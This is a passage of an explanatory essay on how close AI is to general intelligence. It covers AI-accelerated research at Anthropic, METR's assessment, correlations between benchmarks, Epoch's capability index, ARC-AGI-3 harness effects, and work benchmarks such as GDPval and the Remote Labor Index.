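Even the 36 years may be optimistic, because the two trends are probably linked. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Some improvements may therefore be useful only to AI developers who keep adding computing power. Adding it requires electricity, capital and public consent. In the first three months of 2026, data center developers cancelled at least 20 American projects after local opposition.

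The amount of computation in the lifetime anchor has already proved insufficient for general intelligence. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 20 times 10²⁴ operations, yet it scored only 27% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. One likely reason is that evolution has already shaped an infant's brain, so a lifetime of learning does not start from nothing. A more basic reason is that computing power does not supply a design for an intelligent system. The Gradient's essay cites Stuart Dreyfus's comparison of early AI research to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress toward the moon. The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but it does not show that today's methods will produce it.

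### AI that does AI research

AI does not have to start out general if it can extend the range of work it does. A system that could not do a certain kind of work might collect the data, design the training and produce a successor that could. In 2023, Tom Davidson added a version of this feedback to compute-based forecasting with a model in which partly automated research speeds up the development of better algorithms.

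AI already does a large share of the routine work at some developers. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, an estimate the company also expects is too high.

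The same report describes tests of research ability. In one, Claude has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model while keeping the program working. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In a less constrained experiment, human researchers and AI agents each worked on how a weak model could supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week, while a team of Claude agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

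Claude is weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked its models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

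According to an index that Anthropic described in September 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Engadget). Anthropic's own models make the ratings and people supervise the work, so the index is better evidence of how much Anthropic delegates than of how good the work is.

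More delegation does not necessarily mean faster progress, and in September Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 that month.

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported a higher figure in November. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*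 (2026) explains that METR's estimate exceeded the 1.7 in Anthropic's own report on Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Whether this counts as a doubling depends on the method. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the researchers included other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

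The disagreement matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who is now at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it. She adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

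### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cotra's extrapolation depends on the word "compounds". AI can double the pace of research once without setting off further doublings, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model, this happens when

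return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

They set the first term at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the last at about 6.5, the number of points the Epoch index gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times more efficient. The middle term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra index point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

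There is little direct evidence about the middle term. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave researchers no benefit at the time of the earlier model and made them four times as productive by the time of the later one. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the fourfold figure is probably too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

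They judged in September that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger. By October, Anthropic employees were reporting that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Using that figure in the same calculation would raise the estimate, but Infobae reports that METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

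METR's finding of faster progress also cannot show whether that progress is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strongly AI advances feed back into AI development with how quickly further progress becomes harder. In its model, progress can be rapid without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone can see an acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Only the narrow ones are needed to keep the feedback going, so AI could rapidly become better at programming, mathematics and designing its own training while improving slowly at negotiation or teaching. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term because computers can easily check the results of such work.

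This is the most serious objection to the idea that AI will extend its own range. Both the speed-up test at Anthropic and the index used by METR rely heavily on tasks with clear answers, so neither is much evidence about other tasks. Still, an AI system that was good only at improving algorithms might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use, and either would help with many other kinds of work.

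### AI as normal technology

Economists and computer scientists have another reason to doubt that more capable AI will quickly transform work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but to arrive only as fast as people and institutions change.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, developing products from it and the spread of those products. In his slides on their essay, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of a method and an AI code editor as a product built on it. People then have to start using the product, for example to make simple apps for themselves, and adapt how they live and work. A benchmark measures progress in the method. A model may pass a legal exam without being able to find the relevant file, notice that a client is hiding something or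 take responsibility for the advice. In medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag technical ability by decades.

Technology has often been adopted long after it became available. The Gradient's essay gives the example of London Underground drivers, who are still at work although the technology to replace them wholly or partly has existed for decades. But the delay varies a great deal between sectors. At Anthropic, Claude went from writing almost none of the merged code to writing most of it in a little over a year. A software company that builds its own tools doesn't need a regulator's permission to use them, so its experience is a poor guide to how quickly hospitals will adopt AI.

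Even where people adopt AI at once, tasks it cannot do may limit the gain. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of those hours ten times faster but leaves the other 20 unchanged. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 hours, so the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) ≈ 3.6

Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 of its original 100 hours, so it could be at most five times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The Gradient's essay gives a similar example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. AI that writes essays 100 times faster might only double that economy's total output, and buildings would take up a growing share of spending because essays cannot replace them.

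The same limit applies to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary steps, each of which uses computing power. If both steps use the same amount at first and AI improves only one of them, the process can never become more than twice as efficient. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's researchers changed their minds several times during the assessment and were not confident in that conclusion.

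Narayanan and Kapoor's argument and the bottleneck calculation are mainly about how fast AI changes the economy. Neither shows that one system cannot do most cognitive work. The calculation also gives developers a reason to want broader systems, because once AI does most of a job quickly, the greatest gains come from automating the tasks it still cannot do. In the 100-hour project, making the automated 80% of the work 100 times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 times to 4.8 times. Extending the tenfold speed-up to 95% of the work raises the overall speed-up to 6.9 times.

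## Whether models improve at many tasks together

If training teaches skills that many tasks share, a model that is unusually good at one task should also tend to be good at others that seem unrelated. Researchers can check this by comparing many models' scores across benchmarks. This tests the breadth of the models' abilities rather than their level, because scores on different benchmarks could rise and fall together even if every model did worse than people on all of them.

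### How one number can stand for many tests

A correlation measures how closely models' scores on two benchmarks rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, about 0 if models that do better on one benchmark tend to do neither better nor worse on the other, and negative if they tend to do worse.

Five benchmarks have ten pairwise correlations, which principal component analysis condenses. An analyst first rescales each benchmark so that its scores have a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1, which makes the total variance 5. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first component, and its variance divided by 5 is the share of the differences between models that a single number can account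 for. The second component is the best summary of what remains, and so on.

Suppose that all ten correlations are 0.82. No benchmark is special, so all five weights are equal, and the first component has size

1 + 4 × 0.82 = 4.28

The first principal component of the five benchmarks has a size of 4.28. Of this, 1 is a benchmark's own variance, and the remaining 3.28 comes from its correlations with the other four benchmarks. The first component therefore accounts for 4.28/5, or about 86%, of the total variance, and the other four components have a size of 0.18 each. If the benchmarks were unrelated, every component would have size 1, and the first would account for 20%.

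The share also depends on the number of benchmarks. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.5, the share is 60% for five benchmarks and 51% for 39, so the same degree of agreement looks stronger across a handful of tests than across dozens.

Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a general factor to explain it. The first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in human test results.

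### How much the first component explains

Epoch AI is a research organization that tracks AI progress and publishes the capability index METR used in its study of Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined the scores behind that index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. The first principal component captured about half the variance in the scores. Its weights were all positive and fairly even across tests as different as graduate-level science questions, software repair and computer-aided design. Many models were missing scores on many of the tests, and the analyst filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, so the figure of about half depends partly on those estimates.

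The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It separated models that were relatively good at working as agents on a computer from those relatively good at video understanding and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agents, and its models were good at both but not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

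Epoch AI later compared the benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models' scores. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for two in different categories. (One paragraph of Epoch's explanation swaps these figures.) A model's rank on one benchmark was therefore typically almost as good a guide to its rank on a benchmark in another category as to its rank on one in the same category.

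Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a similar pattern in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. They attributed 75% of the variance to one factor, using factor analysis, which is related to principal component analysis but tries to exclude variation peculiar to each test. The benchmark least closely tied to the factor was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, which still correlated with it at 0.77.

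*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores taken from the same public leaderboard in July 2026. Among 96 model configurations with results on all 12 benchmarks, the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance. Zhu found that four benchmarks of professional and agentic work did not form a separate factor. But when Zhu hid one of the four and predicted it from the rest, a three-dimensional summary explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a simple average. This small gain was reversed under a different family of prediction methods.

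A second dimension is easier to see with more benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of these scores and predicted them from the rest. Using two dimensions gave the most accurate predictions, with a typical error of 4.6 points. The first dimension was overall strength, to which all 133 benchmarks contributed in the same direction. The second had coding and handling long documents at one end, and competition mathematics and web research at the other. Four of the five models furthest toward the coding end were Claude models, which makes it less likely that Epoch's faint second component was noise.

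A more varied set of tests needs still more dimensions. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) reports that two components explain 90% of the variance across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that runs from law to chemistry. A collection of 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards needs eight components to reach 90%, which is still far fewer than the number of benchmarks.

Almost all the systems in these samples are general models, because researchers don't test specialist systems, such as protein-folding programs, on unrelated tasks like law exams. The correlations would have been lower if the tables had included specialist systems. The results therefore show that general models differ mainly in overall strength, but not whether they beat specialists.

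### Why a shared upward trend inflates correlations

Scores on nearly all benchmarks have risen over time, and that alone makes benchmarks correlate. Suppose four older models score either 20 or 40 on each of two benchmarks, and four newer models score either 60 or 80, with every combination of scores occurring once in each group. Within each group, the score on one benchmark does not predict the score on the other, so the correlation is 0. Across all eight models, it is 0.80. If five benchmarks were related in this way, their first principal component would explain 84% of the variance, even though the correlations came only from newer models scoring higher on every benchmark.

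Real data have the same problem. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Epoch AI points out that the scores cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

One remedy is to subtract the score predicted from each model's release date and analyze what remains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variation in scores fell from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's sample, the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but this second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 33.

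Both samples still show a large general factor, so newer models beating older ones doesn't fully explain why scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Among models released at about the same time, those that are better at one task tend to be better at others.

Model size, the number of adjustable values in a model, may explain part of the remaining correlation. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed a leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to stand in for size. According to Zhu, allowing for size in those data reduced the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48. But size is a different kind of explanation from the date, because if making a model larger improves most of its abilities at once, the improvement is general in the sense that matters here. Developers usually train larger models on more data too, so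 the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### Krakauer's evidence that the general factor is weakening

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, is the only one of these researchers to argue that the general factor has already peaked. He used data on 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, and 14 benchmarks, with 42% of the possible scores available. The 90% figure comes from a core set of MMLU, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science questions. To follow changes over time, he dropped the science questions, because few early models had been tested on them, and analyzed each period separately.

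| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 all the major developers were building larger versions of much the same design, so their models differed mainly in how advanced they were. Developers then diverged, with some training models to reason at length before answering and others adding tools or extra training in programming, and models began to differ along a second dimension that separated deep reasoning from broad recall.

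The 64% for the last period comes from only four models, and Krakauer warns that no significance test is possible with so few. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from the previous period, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks, one shuffle in 20 still gave a first component of about 64% or more. With four models, chance would produce such a figure more often. The data are therefore compatible with a general factor that weakened, vanished or barely changed.

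Saturation is another possible cause. As models approach full marks on a test, their scores bunch together and the remaining differences are mostly noise, which lowers the test's correlation with other measures. By late 2024, leading models were close to the maximum score on several of these four benchmarks.

The stronger evidence comes from the two middle periods. Across all five core benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one, and each period is too short for the upward trend to explain much of that drop. But each period has only seven models, so this evidence also suggests a decline without establishing it.

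The paper also gives inconsistent numbers of correlations. A set of *n* benchmarks has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight benchmarks, 15 for six and 10 for five. The abstract correctly gives 28 positive correlations for eight benchmarks, but the main text gives 28 for a set of six and, at one point, 15 for the core five. This mix-up hides a difference between the set of eight and the set of six. All the correlations are positive in both, but this means much less for the set of six, where programming and a harder version of MMLU correlate at only 0.04. The weakest correlation in the set of eight is 0.42.

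Krakauer likewise gives an average correlation of 0.82 for both the eight benchmarks and the core five. For the core five, this doesn't match the 90% result, because with nearly equal weights an average of 0.82 would give about 86%, and 90% would need about 0.875. The discrepancy is small and does not affect the main finding.

However, arithmetic alone could explain one of his results. After removing the general factor from the core five benchmarks, he found that the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and he took this as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another. But if we subtract a model's overall score from five equally weighted results, the remainders must add up to zero, so a model above its own average on one test must be below it on another. This forces the average correlation to about −0.25 whether or not any trade-off exists. Only the pattern around that average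 is informative, such as the tendency for scores in competition mathematics and graduate-level science to rise and fall together.

### How Epoch builds its capability index

Epoch AI publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because of the agreement between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the index now combines 41 benchmarks, so that people can compare models released too far apart to have been tested on the same ones. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks make this possible, much as students who sat two exams let a teacher compare the marks of those who sat only one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which it adapted from educational testing.

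Each model has a capability, *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which determines how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. At other capability levels, the expected score also depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

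| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model's index score must rise by about 35 points for its WeirdML score to go from 20% to 80%, but by only about 13 points for the same gain on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, by finding the values that make the observed scores most plausible, and reports a range of uncertainty for each model. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a rise from 130 to 143 does not mean a model is 10% better.

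Epoch AI compares the capability number to a chess player's Elo rating and says that its method assumes each model has one. Evidence that ability has a single dimension therefore has to come from how well the formula fits, not from a rising index. Epoch AI found that the formula predicts individual scores closely, but the fit varies by benchmark. Correlations between the index and its own benchmarks have a median of 0.90 but go as low as 0.46. Epoch AI also says in its *FAQ* that a highly specialized model may get a low index even if it is very capable in its own field.

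The assumption affects METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic, which is based on Anthropic's version of this index. That result could come from broad improvement, or from steep improvement on some of the harder benchmarks and little change on the rest.

### One ability or many

Models' scores on different tasks could rise together for either of two reasons, and the scores could look the same in both cases. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" case, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so raising that ability makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" case, models have many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them at once.

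AI's history contains examples of both, since AlphaGo's training improved only its Go, while training to predict text improved many language tasks at once.

Epoch's analyst takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the many-abilities reading, because Anthropic's investment in coding did not bring comparable strength in advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data and on practice environments that imitate work in particular industries also points toward this reading, since it would be less necessary if one ability carried over to everything. But developers might also buy this material because practice in one industry helps in others.

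Testing models on an unusual task that no developer had trained its models to do would better distinguish between the two interpretations. If models have one underlying ability, their scores should follow their general strength, whereas the two should be mostly unrelated if models have many separate abilities. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they cannot be sure which tasks are unusual. Tests on which leading models do badly also attract the most attention, so the best-known tests are not a representative sample.

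The closest thing to such a result comes from Haznitrama and colleagues, who gave ten models visual puzzles that involve completing a grid of shapes. The models' scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with their average on standard benchmarks. This is weak evidence for separate abilities, because with ten models or fewer the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Several models also misread the images, so the puzzles may have measured visual perception as much as reasoning. When the researchers combined the puzzles with their two other psychological tests, the total correlated with the benchmark average at 0.86.

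A developer could run a cleaner experiment by training two copies of one model, giving only one of them extra practice in a field such as accounting, and then testing both on chemistry and translation. If the copy with extra practice scored higher than the other, that would be transfer from one field to another, and if it scored lower, that would be negative transfer. Researchers cannot isolate this effect by comparing finished models, because their developers changed many things at once.

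On either reading, one system could become very broad. The analyst at Epoch doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can include in training. On the many-abilities reading, however, developers have to pay for every gain, so progress would continue only while investment did. Models would improve first at work that is easy to score and has many paying customers. They could remain poor at other work without benchmarks revealing it, because people tend to build benchmarks for the tasks that developers want to improve.

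## Tests of general models against human performance

Correlations between benchmarks show that models differ mainly in overall strength, but they do not show how the strongest models compare with people. That comparison requires a human baseline, a record or standard of what people achieve on the same tasks. Researchers have used such baselines to test models on unfamiliar games, the range of human mental abilities, paid work and tasks of increasing length. The results vary from near-perfect scores to almost total failure, partly because the tests measure different things and partly because "human performance" can mean the performance of a passer-by or of an experienced professional.

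### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games test a small part of that ability. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. In one maze, the player has to work out how to get past guards and moving patrols. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

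The score depends on how many actions a model takes. If the typical person who completes a level needs *h* actions and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is

(*h* / *a*)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as a person therefore scores 25%, and one that never finishes the level scores zero. The foundation limits the credit for taking fewer actions than a person, and gives later levels more weight because a player can sometimes complete the first level by luck. A model with an overall score of 30% may have completed many more than 30% of the levels but used more actions than a person would, so the score is not the share of games it solved.

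Scores on the foundation's standard setup rose quickly during 2026.

| Model | Month | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, though not every person solved every game they tried. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them completed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who tried the easiest game completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried one of the hardest did.

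### Why one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model, passes its moves back, and determines how much information the model keeps from one move to the next.

The standard harness lets a model see its past moves and any notes it chose to write, but discards its private reasoning after every move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

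ARC Prize then tested Astra with a similar harness, the Provider Adapter. The results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show how important memory is.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better on its lowest setting with the adapter than on its highest setting without it. Without the adapter, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning puts more of its thinking into the notes, which the standard harness keeps.

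Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record scores depend on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't support this. It mentions preserved reasoning and summaries, which would be useful in any long task, but no advice about the games. Advice about particular games can help unevenly. A harness that Duke University researchers developed on a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

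The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The 99.9% is more informative for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking moments earlier. Chollet told The Decoder that letting providers use different settings is acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

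By that comparison, Astra learns these games better than most people. With the adapter and maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and the baseline excludes people who never finished the level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. But Astra's best run cost about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

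This result counts against a claim the foundation made in the spring. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that models can reason well only in subjects that their training covered thoroughly and where a computer can check the answers, and concluded that they remain "bound to task-specific training". The foundation also expected models to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. But Astra worked out the rules of games it had not seen, wrote them in a compact notation it made up as it went along, and then played efficiently.

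However, developers may have given their models practice on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, which consist of static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' numerical color code in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful but does not rule it out.

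Each game also has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. For these reasons, ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) reports that models with higher scores on the earlier ARC puzzles were not consistently better at practical tasks or more popular with users. The comparison covers only a few older models, but it is a reason not to treat a game score as a measure of usefulness.

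### Scores across ten mental abilities

The ten-ability test that Hendrycks and colleagues designed would reveal whether a model that learned every game in an afternoon had forgotten them all by the next day. These are the published scores for each ability, out of 10.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
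| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Nearly all the improvement came in mathematics, reasoning, reading and writing, sight, and hearing. Long-term memory storage did not improve. Most colleagues could answer its test questions, such as what we discussed with a client yesterday, or how to format a balance sheet to the standard agreed earlier in the week. GPT-5 also got none of the four points for avoiding invented facts. One question for this ability asks for Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the correct response is that there was no such campaign.

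GPT-5's results were similarly uneven in visual processing, where it scored 4. It got two of the three points for generating images and video, but none for visual reasoning, which includes deciding whether two shapes are the same object seen from different angles.

The project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on the 2025 scores in November. Newer models would probably score very differently on some of the tests. For example, GPT-5 scored zero out of one on a test of adaptation, in which the player must infer a sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", but Astra succeeded at ARC-AGI-3, which required much the same skill.

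How much memory has improved is less clear. The Provider Adapter lets Astra keep its reasoning through a long game, but an employee has to remember a correction for months and apply it without a reminder. Developers can store notes outside the model and feed them back when they seem relevant. Whether this would earn full marks depends on the system retrieving the right note without being asked.

Because all ten abilities count equally, the total is useful for showing that a model lacks something most adults have. But it is a poor guide to which jobs the model could do, since a translator and an air traffic controller need very different mixes of these abilities.

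### Single deliverables and whole freelance projects

Two benchmarks introduced in the autumn of 2025 test paid work directly, and at first sight they contradict each other.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief, preparing a nursing care plan or building a financial spreadsheet. Each task comes with any files it needs. Other experts in the occupation then compare a model's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which is better or call it a tie.

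At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. On this evidence, models had reached the level of experienced professionals on a wide range of desk tasks.

The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete. They include architectural drawings, animated videos, small computer games and product designs. Half took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work as at least equal to the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of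 projects. Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 3.75%. Both systems are much older than Astra, so these figures don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

The benchmarks differ in what counts as success. Suppose a project has five parts, the client needs all of them, and an agent has a 47.6% chance of doing each one acceptably. If the chances are independent, it completes the whole project only 2.4% of the time:

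0.476⁵ ≈ 0.024

The result is close to Manus's score only by coincidence, because winning a comparison is not the same as satisfying a client, and not all the projects have five parts. But the calculation shows that a model can match professionals on half of all individual documents and still fail almost every large project. If it succeeded on 83% of the parts, it would complete 39% of five-part projects.

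The two tests also cover different kinds of work. GDPval consists mostly of documents, slides and spreadsheets, which suit models trained on text. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to use design or video software and then check the result by eye. Agents often submitted work with faults that an experienced freelancer would notice before sending it, such as files that would not open, videos much shorter than the client had ordered, and houses that changed shape from one drawing to the next.

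Neither benchmark covers a whole job. In GDPval, somebody has already decided what needs doing and gathered the relevant files, which is often the hardest part. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. GDPval is more useful to a manager deciding whether to use AI for a first draft, and the Remote Labor Index to one deciding whether to stop hiring freelancers.

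### How long a task a model can finish

METR's time horizon can be used to study how task length affects model performance within a single benchmark. METR has skilled people complete tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records or estimates how long each one takes. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve relating a model's success rate to the human time, and the 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A five-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

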